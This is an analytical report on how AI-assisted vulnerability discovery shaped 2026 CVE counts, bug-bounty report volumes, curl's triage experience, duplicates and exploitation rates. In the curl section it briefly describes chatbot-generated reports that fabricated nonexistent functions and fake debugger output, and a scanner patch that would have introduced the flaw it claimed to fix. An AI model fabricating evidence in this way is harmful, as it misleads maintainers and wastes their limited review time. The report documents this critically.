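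The monthly CVE total more than doubled between June and October, which made the article's subtitle out of date. The subtitle said the flood of AI finds "hasn’t fully manifested itself" in the catalogue. We don't know whether more than 24 CNAs have now accelerated, since the same 24 could be publishing much more. The article had given a reason to expect a delay, which is that people have to argue over reports, assign numbers and write entries before discoveries reach the catalogue.

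### Where the extra entries came from

The first months of the year were very different from the summer. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) broke down the January to April entries by CNA.

| CNA | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 |
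| Patchstack (mainly WordPress plugins) | 3,219 | 1,828 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 |

GitHub and VulnCheck together added 4,339 CVEs, while the whole catalogue grew by 4,324 over the same months in Epoch AI's table. The rest of the catalogue therefore had no net growth. Chrome and Mozilla published more, but Patchstack and MITRE published less.

Gamblin concluded that this was "not a vulnerability explosion". GitHub had enlarged its team and was assigning CVE numbers to old advisories that had never had one. VulnCheck was numbering flaws that no other CNA had claimed. He expected the growth to level off once GitHub had worked through its old advisories. His model projected 5,784 CVEs for October, but the actual figure was almost three times as high.

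Old advisories can't be the whole explanation, because GitHub also received far more new reports. In GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), Madison Ficorilli, who leads the team that curates its advisories, writes that private vulnerability reports, which people send when they think they have found a flaw, rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub received almost 4,000 requests for CVE numbers in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. It granted between 91 and 94 percent of requests throughout the surge, so a looser standard for assigning numbers doesn't explain the increase.

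Garrity also quotes Ficorilli as saying that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3 percent of the volume and no project for more than about 7 percent. Unlike the symlink jump of August 2008, the increase therefore can't be attributed to one researcher, but one AI model could still be behind much of it, because thousands of reporters could be using the same model.

Part of the increase came from more people searching. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reports that vulnerability reports on GitHub quadrupled in the first quarter compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of reporters more than doubled, so reports per reporter less than doubled. Better tools may have made each person more productive and also drawn in newcomers who couldn't have found a flaw without them. But a forecaster who attributes the full fourfold increase to improved detection is mistaking growth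 in the number of searchers for growth in skill.

By mid-May, CVE counts had also risen for many vendors. Garrity compared their counts for the year to date with those for the same period of 2025.

| Vendor | Increase |
|---|---|
| Chrome | 563% |
| VMware | 181% |
| Apache | 170% |
| Mozilla | 157% |
| HPE | 132% |
| F5 | 114% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 37% |

Such different products are unlikely to have become worse at the same time, so the increases probably have a common cause. AI tools are the obvious candidate, and Garrity agrees, though he warns that he can't attribute every increase to them. But several of these vendors took part in Glasswing, and their increases may have come from that program, which paid for a search and set a date for it. Glasswing is a weaker explanation for HPE and F5, which were not among the partners Garrity named, but his list was incomplete.

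### Other reasons for a rising count

Administrative changes can affect the total. In February 2024, the Linux kernel team became a CNA and began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes. In Epoch AI's data, the average for the last quarter of that year was 40 percent higher than a year earlier, the largest such rise in the table before 2026. Linux can't explain much of the 2026 rise, though. It was already publishing at its new rate in early 2025, and according to Gamblin's figures it added only 218 CVEs in the first four months of 2026.

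More organizations can now issue CVE numbers as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock (2026) gives this as a reason never to divide exploited vulnerabilities by published ones, since only the published count grows when the CVE Program admits more CNAs. Some of this effect is work moving from MITRE to other CNAs. Gamblin attributes MITRE's decline to the hundreds of CNAs that now number flaws in their own products.

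Epoch AI dates entries by publication, which distorts the counts even when nobody is filling in old numbers. CNAs work business days and publish in batches. According to Gamblin, 43 percent of entries from January to April appeared on a Tuesday or Wednesday. On March 25 the catalogue gained 619 entries, more than half from Patchstack and Linux. Monthly totals smooth out most of this variation, but not longer delays. From mid-April GitHub's reviewers fell behind, first by about a week and then, for many advisories, by several weeks. With such a backlog, the published count can keep rising for some time after the number of new reports stops rising.

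Vendors searching their own old code can produce the steepest jumps. SecurityWeek's *Google's Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* reports that Chrome's security notices each marked a handful of flaws as "reported by Google" in late March and early April, then 16 on April 15, 21 on April 28, and 100 on May 5. Chrome could not have become several times more dangerous in three weeks. Google may have adopted a better model, run an existing one across more of the code, or released fixes it had been preparing for months, and the notices would look the same in each case.

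Publicity must have contributed as well, and Epoch AI concedes that interest in finding bugs probably explains part of the spike. But the attention to Mythos Preview came too late to have started it, since Anthropic announced the model on April 7. The number of reporters on GitHub had already doubled by the end of March, and Poleg dates the rise at the large vendors to February and March. Some of those early CVEs may have come from private use of Mythos Preview, but the thousands of people reporting flaws on GitHub did not have access to it.

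New software adds flaws too, and AI products are the fastest-growing example. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GTIG counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software for 2026, 782 of them in frameworks for coordinating agents. CNAs published about 26,000 more CVEs from January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Even if all 1,500 flaws were additional to the 2025 count, AI software would explain only around 6 percent of the increase.

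A single vendor can have as large an effect on the total. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle patched a record 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update. If all of them had been new CVEs published that month, they would have made up 15 percent of the catalogue's July total. Some probably had CVE numbers already, because Oracle's products contain other organizations' software. Greig reports that GTIG also found that a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures. Some of the summer's growth in published CVEs was therefore concentrated in a few vendors, unlike the broad surge in reports on GitHub.

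### Why GTIG's totals differ

GTIG and Epoch AI agree that disclosures surged, but not on the number in any given month.

| Month of 2026 | GTIG | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5,045 | 4,275 |
| July | 10,477 | 9,757 |
| August | 10,740 | 12,252 |

GTIG's total is higher than Epoch AI's in January and July but lower in August. Later corrections to the catalogue can't account for these differences. Gamblin counted 4,283 CVEs for January from the same repository in early May, and more than six months later Epoch AI's copy had only eight fewer. Other counts are also close to Epoch AI's. The National Vulnerability Database had recorded 45,207 flaws by late July, according to Carrier Management, and Epoch AI's monthly totals add up to 44,661 through July. For the first eight months, Zero Day Clock has 57,883 and Epoch AI has 56,913.

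The most likely explanation is that GTIG assigns flaws to months differently. It tracks disclosures, and a vendor's notice can make a flaw public before anyone publishes its CVE entry. If GTIG uses the earlier date, it counts some flaws a month or more earlier. Its report came out on September 30, when some flaws disclosed in August might still have lacked a CVE entry, so the August count would be too low. This would produce the pattern in the table, although a difference in sources could also contribute.

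The choice of series greatly affects how fast the surge appears. From January to August, GTIG's total doubled about every 6.4 months and Epoch AI's about every 4.6. Forecasters should use one series consistently and exclude the newest month from any growth rate.

### Old flaws or a lasting flow

The rise could come from new tools clearing out flaws that built up over decades, in which case the count will fall once they are gone. It could also be the start of a permanently higher rate of discovery. A small model shows how the two cases would differ.

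Suppose existing software contains 10,000 flaws that a new tool can detect, and programmers add 200 more each month. Each month the tool's users find a fifth of those that remain. The number they find in month m is

200 + 1,800 × 0.8^(m − 1)

| Month | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,352 |
| 6 | 790 |
| 12 | 355 |
| 24 | 211 |

The monthly count spikes at first, then falls toward 200, the number of new flaws per month. A tool that found half of the remaining flaws each month would produce a higher spike and a faster fall, but the count would still settle at 200, because in the long run nobody can find flaws faster than programmers write them. The count settles higher only if the tool detects flaws in new code that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or if programmers introduce more flaws.

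The 2026 total could still reflect a backlog, even though it looks nothing like this falling curve. Vendors started searching at different times, so their combined count can rise for a long time even if each vendor's count spikes and then falls. New models can also find flaws that earlier ones missed. Gamblin notes that Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and that a newer model later found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Most of the 271 were presumably there during the earlier search. If models keep improving, they could keep producing backlogs for years.

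GitHub wrote that May was "not a one-time spike", but its evidence was three busy months in a row, which a large backlog would also produce. Garrity left the question open. The most recent data are consistent with slowing growth. CNAs published an average of 395 CVEs a day in August, 497 in September, 549 in October and about 576 in the first three weeks of November. The daily rate rose 26 percent from August to September and 5 percent from October to November. It is too early to call this a peak, and the same slowdown would occur if reviewers had reached the limit of what they can process.

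The history of individual products would be more informative than the total. If a vendor is clearing a backlog, its count should peak and then fall over several releases, even while the total for all CNAs rises. Curl's releases after the Mythos Preview scan, with 18, 9 and 22 fixes, show no clear decline yet. The age of the flaws would also help distinguish a backlog from a lasting flow. Most fixes in a backlog are to old code, and the average age of the fixed flaws should fall as the old ones run out, whereas most fixes in a lasting flow should be to recent code. A forecaster can estimate these ages for open-source projects by tracing each flaw to the version that introduced it.

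A fall in the count would also be ambiguous. Flaws that developers fix before releasing a program normally get no CVE number. If vendors start running AI tools on new code before they ship it, the same tools that raised the count in 2026 could push it below its old level without becoming less capable.

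## Invalid reports, duplicates and the limits of triage

Published counts also depend on the people who check reports, who can read only a limited number each week. Since 2025, AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing a vulnerability report, but not by much the effort of checking one. Curl's maintainers have documented the consequences unusually well, partly because they try to publish rejected reports as well as valid ones.

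### Curl's bounty and its aftermath

Curl opened its bounty program in April 2019. By the time it closed, the program had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). In earlier years, somewhat more than 15 percent of submissions were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent.

Some invalid reports took a lot of time to reject. Brockmeier describes one from May 2025, whose sender claimed to have a new exploit against curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept and debugger output, but the function it named did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it.

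Report volume is misleading because it can rise while the number of real flaws falls. Suppose a project gets 100 reports in one year and 15 percent are valid, which gives 15 real flaws. The next year it gets 200 reports and 5 percent are valid, which gives 10. Reports have doubled, but real flaws have fallen by a third, and the maintainers have read 190 invalid reports instead of 85.

Curl's own figures were close to these. Stenberg said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026) that the project received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. If the number of valid reports had held steady, their share would have halved to about 7.5 percent. It fell further, so the bounty program probably received fewer real vulnerabilities. Stenberg wondered whether hunters had already found the easy flaws in the program's first five years.

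In one week of December 2025, the curl team received twelve submissions on HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of December 20. The team was also busy that week with a stream of good reports, some of them sent by email. A count based on curl's HackerOne page would have shown no valid reports for the week.

Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day.

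Curl's bug bounty paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed vulnerability, so even if only 5 percent of a sender's reports were valid, each was worth about $57 on average. Anyone who could produce reports with a chatbot for less than that would profit. In January 2026 the curl team received seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, and the bounty ended on the last day of the month.

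Curl also left HackerOne for GitHub's private reporting feature. It received only eight reports there in February, one of them valid, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of February 27, 2026. Nobody could say whether ending the bounty or changing platforms had reduced the number of reports. Two of the team's complaints about GitHub's system, listed in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), concern measurement. The maintainers could not label reports as AI slop for their statistics, and they could not publish invalid reports. They returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without a bounty, and new reports came in immediately.

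Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) says the confirmed share of security reports to curl had returned to 15 to 16 percent, with reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By late May, the curl team was getting more than one a day, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). On one public holiday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, which his letter of May 18, 2026 equates to two months' worth two years earlier.

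| Year | Reports | Share valid | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Two | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Three | 400 | 15% | 60 |

Reports double each time, but the number of real flaws first falls by a third and then grows sixfold. By mid-November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as its bug bounty had rewarded in nearly seven years.

It is hard to isolate the cause of the improvement, because within a few weeks curl stopped paying for reports and changed platforms twice, and AI companies released better models. Better models seem the likelier main cause, since people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and Wireshark, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and those projects can't all have dropped a bounty that winter. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that several bounty platforms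 also date the surge in AI-assisted reports to February. One of them, HackenProof, attributes it to Claude Opus 4.6's ability to work through larger codebases.

Bounty payments explain less of the earlier flood of reports to curl than the end of its bounty might suggest. In HackerOne's data, reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid, did not rise meaningfully over the four quarters in which curl's rose sharply. A maintainer at Stenberg's February talk had seen a 600 percent increase in such reports at a project that never paid bounties.

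### What counts as invalid

Google's experience in the autumn of 2026 seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote that same autumn that slop had practically disappeared since the spring. On October 1 the company stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program until early 2027. HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026), from a Hungarian technology site, explains that automated submissions had increased sharply and the overwhelming majority were invalid.

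Part of the disagreement is over what "invalid" means. Google had complained in March about two kinds of report. In one, the AI flagged code that no attack could reach. In the other, the bug was real but didn't affect security. Stenberg doesn't count the second kind as a vulnerability, but he doesn't call it slop either, because it gives him a bug to fix.

A scan of curl shows how much the definition matters. On November 5, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects, sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

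| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch proposed in the last finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. By the usual measure, 11 percent of the findings were valid, which is below curl's average for 2026. But 41 of the 45 (91 percent) identified something that needed fixing. The model was good at detecting faults but bad at judging which ones mattered for security, a judgment an attacker would also have to make.

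The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious the best find was. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported the only curl flaw rated high severity in 2026. The flaw lets a malicious server run code on a machine that connects to it, but only under conditions that Stenberg considers very hard to meet.

For a forecaster, a valid duplicate counts as a success at finding a flaw, while a fabrication counts as a failure. Many statistics group the two together as noise because neither gives the maintainer anything new.

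### Platform statistics and maintainers' accounts

Platforms and companies that receive many reports agree that volume rose steeply in 2026. HackerOne announced a record for March. In *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), Lee, its vice president of operations, announced another for the third quarter. Ng gives figures for HackenProof and Immunefi, which specialize in cryptocurrency projects. Wordfence, which secures WordPress sites, covers the flaws reported to it in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), and the software company Elastic covers its own bounty program in *Agents vs. agents*.

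| Recipient | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | To March 2026 | Up 76% on the year |
| HackerOne | Third quarter of 2026 | Up 22% on the second quarter |
| HackenProof | Third quarter of 2026 | About 6,100 a month, 2.4 times December's number |
| Immunefi | January–September 2026 | Up 136% on the year |
| Wordfence | October 2025 to spring 2026 | Up 453% |
| Elastic | First half of 2026 | Over 1,390, more than in 2024 and 2025 together |

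These figures count all submissions, valid or not. HackerOne reports that about 25 percent of findings were confirmed exploitable, and that this share held steady as submissions grew. If so, confirmed exploitable findings also rose by about 76 percent. The share rated high or critical rose to 32 percent, from the usual 26 to 28 percent.

Payments grew much more slowly. HackerOne's 2025 report gave total bounties of $81 million, according to SecurityBrief US, and HackerOne (2026) gives $89.1 million for the year to June 2026, an increase of 10 percent. The payment and submission figures don't cover exactly the same periods, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. The additional valid reports may have gone to programs that pay little or nothing, or may still have been waiting for payment.

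AI reporters also differ widely in accuracy, which the platforms' averages don't show. In 2025, fully autonomous agents filed more than 560 valid reports on HackerOne with a 49 percent success rate, while fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received was real. Many of those 560 were probably from XBOW, which had the same success rate and checked its reports before sending them. Curl was receiving reports from people who had asked a chatbot to find a vulnerability and trusted its answer.

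Michiel Prins of HackerOne told Computer Weekly that curl's experience looked "meaningfully different" from that of many other programs. He pointed out that open-source teams are small and deal with reporters almost directly, whereas most HackerOne customers pay for triage. He has an interest in saying so, but Stenberg agrees that curl was hit harder than the average project.

The Node.js project shows how an average can miss what maintainers experience. Its report volume was flat or slightly declining in the data HackerOne gave to Stenberg. But in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the Node.js team describes a growing number of low-quality reports that became more than it could handle over the winter holidays. Both accounts can be true if the mix of reports worsened without their number rising, or if the surge came after the four quarters covered by HackerOne's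 data.

Wordfence asks reporters whether they used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16 percent in the first full week of tracking to about 66 percent in the spring of 2026. The company pays the same either way, so reporters have little reason to lie, unlike at curl, where admitting AI use invited suspicion. Some of the rise could still come from reporters becoming more willing to disclose AI use.

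### Queues, closures and rewards

Once a triage team is checking as many reports as it can, the number it accepts no longer rises with the number of valid reports submitted. If a team can check 60 reports a week and a quarter of all reports are valid, it will accept about 15 a week whether it receives 60 or 120.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arriving per week | 40 | 120 |
| Valid reports arriving | 10 | 30 |
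| Reports checked | 40 | 60 |
| Valid reports accepted | 10 | 15 |
| Growth of the queue per week | 0 | 60 |

Real finds have tripled, but the accepted count has risen by only half, and it can't rise further until the triage team gets bigger or faster. After ten weeks the queue holds 600 reports, and a new one waits ten weeks for review. If the team buys a tool that doubles its speed, the accepted count will double, and an observer could easily mistake the increase for progress in AI vulnerability research.

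The curl team stopped assessing reports a few days before a release so that it could concentrate, then returned to an "extensive queue", as Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of September 5, 2026. The team already knew that some of the reports were true, and most had come from AISLE. None of them could appear in the CVE catalogue before the next release. Reports also wait after they are validated. Among HackerOne's customers, the number of valid reports still open rose 131 percent from 2024 to 2026, although teams resolved critical ones 61 percent faster.

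Closures remove finds from the record altogether. When curl closed its inbox for July 2026, the maintainers expected a flood of reports on their return. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of August 8, 2026, seven arrived in the first week, about the same rate as in late May, and one was valid. At one report a day, the month's closure left about 30 reports out of the series, and few people seem to have saved theirs for the reopening. Some probably turned to other projects. A forecaster comparing July with June would wrongly conclude that AI bug hunting had collapsed, and Google's closure will leave a similar gap in the winter's figures.

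A cap on submissions distorts a count more subtly, because it affects the most productive reporters most. Apple limits how many reports one researcher can have open and imposes waiting periods. HotHardware, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Bynario, an Italian startup, used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential macOS vulnerabilities in three weeks. One could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but Apple's system rejected the report because Bynario had reached its limit. Apple later contacted Bynario to review the flaw manually.

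If the cap were five open reports, a company with 50 findings and a person with five would each have five reports in Apple's records until Apple closed some. The count would then mostly measure how many people report and how quickly Apple closes their reports, and it would hardly change if reporters became more skilled.

Rewards also affect what people send. Curl paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, which Stenberg thinks is why reporters labeled everything critical. Katie Moussouris, who set up bug bounties at Microsoft and for the US government, told Computer Weekly that any payment can be enough of an incentive when AI does the work cheaply. HackerOne's reputation points reward volume even without money, and publicity can take the place of both money and points. AISLE's staff reported 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual,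 and the company advertises the results.

Slow triage can also drive skilled people away. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, the well-known researcher Shubham Shah says he can't see himself continuing to send original research to certain programs that treat him the same as reporters who have no credibility. If others do the same, AI's share of accepted finds will rise even if AI doesn't improve.

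### Duplicates as evidence that a capability has spread

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on its security mailing list, caused by different people finding the same flaws with the same tools. He advised anyone who finds a bug with AI to assume that someone else has found it too. The duplication is a nuisance for maintainers, but it may be the most useful thing in the reports for a forecaster, since attackers can use those tools as well.

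Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each person searching it with an AI tool has a 5 percent chance of finding any given one. If everybody reports what they find, the expected number of distinct flaws reported by n people is

100 × (1 − 0.95^n)

| People searching | Reports | Distinct flaws | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 | 500 | 99 | 401 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 |

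From the first row to the second, the number of people able to find these flaws grows tenfold, but the number of credited flaws grows only two and a half times. From the second row to the third, the number of people grows tenfold again, and the number of credited flaws hardly changes. Duplicates rise at each step. A catalogue that lists each flaw once therefore can't show whether a hundred people have a skill or a thousand do.

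In reality, some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes duplicates more informative about individual flaws. If six unrelated people report the same vulnerability within a week, it is probably easy to find with current tools, and an attacker who looked may have found it too. Stenberg drew this conclusion in April, warning that it was a good time for "the bad guys", who could run the same tools before projects had fixed the flaws.

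Duplicates have other causes, though. A flaw that stays open for ten weeks attracts more of them than one that stays open for two, so a growing queue produces more duplicates even if the number of people searching is constant. One person can file the same flaw from several accounts. Simple flaws attracted duplicates long before language models, because everyone ran the same scanners. Follow-up finds also make reports harder to interpret, because they are new but required less skill than the originals. As soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers give them to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes.

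A better measure is therefore the number of independent reporters per valid flaw in the week after the first report, compared only among flaws of similar difficulty. Even this measure could count a hundred people using the same model as a hundred reporters, although they are evidence of only one capability. Most of them would lose that capability at once if the developer withdrew the model or made it refuse such work.

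Stenberg noticed that curl's duplicate reports had become extremely detailed in 2026, in a way he thought people writing by hand could not have managed. Ordinary scanners produce duplicates of simple flaws, but they don't write long, matching explanations of how a flaw works.

### What the remedies do to later counts

HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identities in the third quarter of 2026. This makes it harder for banned users to return under another name and makes the number of reporters per flaw more reliable, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI did. If reports fall after the change, it might also be because honest people who prefer to remain anonymous stopped submitting them.

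Node.js went further and required reporters to have a record of past success, set at a HackerOne signal (the average score described earlier) of at least 1.0. On HackerOne's points scale, someone whose reports all end as resolved or not applicable reaches 1.0 if at least half are resolved. Since February 19, newcomers with no signal have had to contact the security team on Slack instead. Node's HackerOne statistics therefore now leave out beginners with powerful agents, whom a forecaster of widespread AI offense would want to know about.

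Other programs, such as GitHub's, now require a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete security impact. GitHub closes reports in excluded categories as not applicable, and the reporter loses points. Apple asks for evidence such as captured target flags, pieces of data that a researcher can obtain only if the attack works. Reports accepted under these rules are better evidence of offensive skill than earlier ones because they require exploiting a flaw as well as finding it. But the rules favor flaws that are easy to demonstrate, and AI has made demonstrating them easier. Stenberg says a proof of concept used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two".

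Firedancer, a team that builds software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, has charged for reports since October 2026. To have a report considered for a bounty, a researcher must destroy one SOL, the network's currency, and doesn't get it back even if the report is valid but a duplicate. Such a charge makes sense for a reporter only if

chance of a reward × size of the reward > charge

If submitting a report costs $100 and the bounty is $2,000, a report is worth submitting only when its chance of earning the bounty exceeds 5 percent. The average curl report of 2025 would have been unprofitable on those terms. If half of all valid findings are duplicates, which earn nothing, the reporter needs to be more than 10 percent sure that the flaw is real. People will therefore hold back findings they expect others to have made already, and duplicates will fall even though just as many people can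 find those flaws. Stenberg decided against a fee for curl because international payments are troublesome and some people with real findings would stay away.

Immunefi removes duplicates more directly, with a new tool that can flag one before the researcher submits it. This saves everyone time but may leave no report to count. Unless Immunefi publishes how often the tool flags duplicates, outsiders lose their best evidence of how widely a capability has spread.

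AI triage is becoming common too. HackenProof says AI handles 70 percent of its submissions without human help, and the company wants to reach 85 percent by the end of 2026. HackerOne's agents close clear spam and duplicates. Elastic tested its triage agent on 3,300 real reports and found that it agreed with human decisions 85 percent of the time, at $2 a report.

Agreement with human reviewers is a weak measure of a triage agent when most reports are invalid. If 15 of 100 reports are real, an agent that rejects all 100 agrees with a perfect human reviewer 85 percent of the time but misses every flaw. An agent that accepts 13 of the real reports and 13 of the invalid ones gets the same score. Elastic's agent may choose among more than two outcomes, in which case 85 percent is more impressive. A forecaster needs to know the share of real flaws that the agent rejects, because a change in the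 triage model could raise or lower the number of accepted reports while the reporters' skill stayed the same.

Since October 26, 2026, curl's maintainers have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, so that others can help with the work. If someone sends one to HackerOne anyway, the team closes it as "informative" and asks the reporter to resubmit it on GitHub. A confirmed flaw still gets a CVE, but on HackerOne it looks like a report that required no action. The maintainers are also raising the threshold for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. They can't simply refuse to assign CVEs to low-severity flaws, because someone else could then assign them under the CVE Program's appeals process.

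## Exploitation and intrusions in the wild

A defender's bug report can wait weeks for triage, but attackers can exploit a flaw without anyone reviewing it first. If AI has made attackers more capable, the change should eventually appear in records of exploited flaws and intrusions. Those records are also incomplete, because they include only attacks that someone has noticed and published evidence of.

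### Who notices that attackers used a flaw

Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) differ widely in length. Jericho (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, gives the totals for mid-April 2026 as 1,559 on CISA's list, 4,757 on VulnCheck's, and 7,014 in the vulnerability database VulnDB. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that his company's list contains everything on CISA's, plus flaws with other public evidence of exploitation.

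A list of exploited flaws can grow without any new attacks. VulnDB had 4,123 exploited flaws at the start of 2025, and Jericho writes that not all of the almost 3,000 added since then were newly exploited. Much of the growth came from an effort to catalogue past cases.

Growth in recorded exploitation also depends on who looks for it. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026. Seventy-nine organizations were the first to report exploitation of these flaws, and six of them supplied more than half of the cases. Two of the six, Patchstack and Wordfence, specialize in WordPress and supplied 90 cases. This helps explain why content management systems, the software behind many websites, account for a third of the list. VulnCheck also monitors canaries, which are real vulnerable machines that it leaves online. They recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed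 only 12 of those 61.

### Exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure

The 495 flaws were 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose 45 percent. Garrity (2026) calculates in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the ratio of these flaws to published CVEs fell from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent. About 200 flaws reached the list within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. If attackers had been using AI to turn the growing number of new CVEs into attacks, these early cases would probably have increased first.

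VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation seems to show the opposite. It fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which CyberScoop (2026) reported as attackers exploiting vulnerabilities much faster. VulnCheck's breakdown by age makes this less clear. Its chart includes a second set of figures, presumably for 2025 because they add up to 884, the company's total for that year.

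| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share exploited within 31 days barely changed, at 38 and 39 percent. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old, and a growing catalogue can cause that without attackers working any faster. Suppose attackers exploit 1 percent of flaws one month after publication and another 1 percent after two years. When CNAs publish 1,000 flaws a year, attackers exploit ten young flaws and ten old ones. If publication doubles, they exploit 20 young flaws and ten old ones, and the median age drops to one month.

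The second row of the table is more worrying. In half a year, attackers exploited 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025, so the rate nearly doubled. Attackers who use AI to work out exploits from published fixes would add cases to this row. But the increase could also come from CNAs publishing CVEs sooner. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that for some flaws a public advisory comes first, then exploitation, and only then the CVE. Publishing those CVEs sooner would move cases from the first row, which did shrink, to the second.

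### Do attackers favor the flaws that AI finds?

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 CVEs on VulnCheck's list of AI-assisted discoveries, or 1.3 percent. Garrity compares this with the 1.4 percent rate for all vulnerabilities and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. With only 14 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half to about one and a half times the general rate.

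The two percentages also measure different things. Garrity defines the 1.4 percent as the number of newly exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. At least 148 of the 495 exploited flaws were published before those six months, so they count in the numerator but not in the denominator. By contrast, the 14 exploited flaws found by AI are all among the 1,061 in the denominator.

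A fair comparison counts exploited flaws within a single group of CVEs, which is possible for 2025. According to BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report*, 47.7 percent of that year's 884 exploited flaws, or about 422, were also disclosed in 2025. CNAs published 48,244 CVEs that year, according to figures from the security company Synack in Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), so about 0.9 percent of the CVEs published in 2025 were among that year's exploited flaws.

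VulnCheck's age figures suggest that roughly 0.6 to 1.0 percent of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 are known to have been exploited. The lower figure counts the roughly 200, out of some 35,000, that reached VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication. The upper figure counts every exploited flaw less than a year old, including those published in 2025.

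| Group | Exploited | CVEs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted discoveries | 14 | 1,061 | 1.3% |
| VulnCheck's general ratio, flaws of any age | 495 | about 35,000 | 1.4% |
| Published and exploited in 2025 | about 422 | 48,244 | 0.9% |
| Published in the first half of 2026, exploited within 31 days | about 200 | about 35,000 | 0.6% |

At the 2025 rate, about nine of the 1,061 flaws would be exploited. Chance alone would produce 14 or more about 9 percent of the time, so the excess is suggestive at most. The right rate for comparison also depends on how long attackers have had to use each flaw, which varies because the flaws on the AI list were published at different times.

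The types of flaws AI finds could explain the excess. Remote code execution flaws on servers or users' machines make up 24 percent of all disclosed vulnerabilities but 50 percent of exploited ones, according to Microsoft figures in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*. Attackers therefore exploit these flaws at about twice the average rate and other flaws at about two-thirds of it. If half of the flaws found by AI allow remote code execution, as in Google's data, the expected number exploited rises from nine to about 13, so 14 would not be unusual.

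Garrity's conclusion is therefore sounder than the comparison he based it on. Attackers may well exploit AI-found flaws more often than the average CVE, but probably because finders use AI on the same software and kinds of flaw that attackers prefer. None of the 14 cases, which include flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel and ActiveMQ, is in itself evidence of an AI attacker, because a person could have written any of the exploits after reading the advisory. Only one of the 126 CVEs from Anthropic's Project Glasswing was on the exploited list, which is too few to support a comparison.

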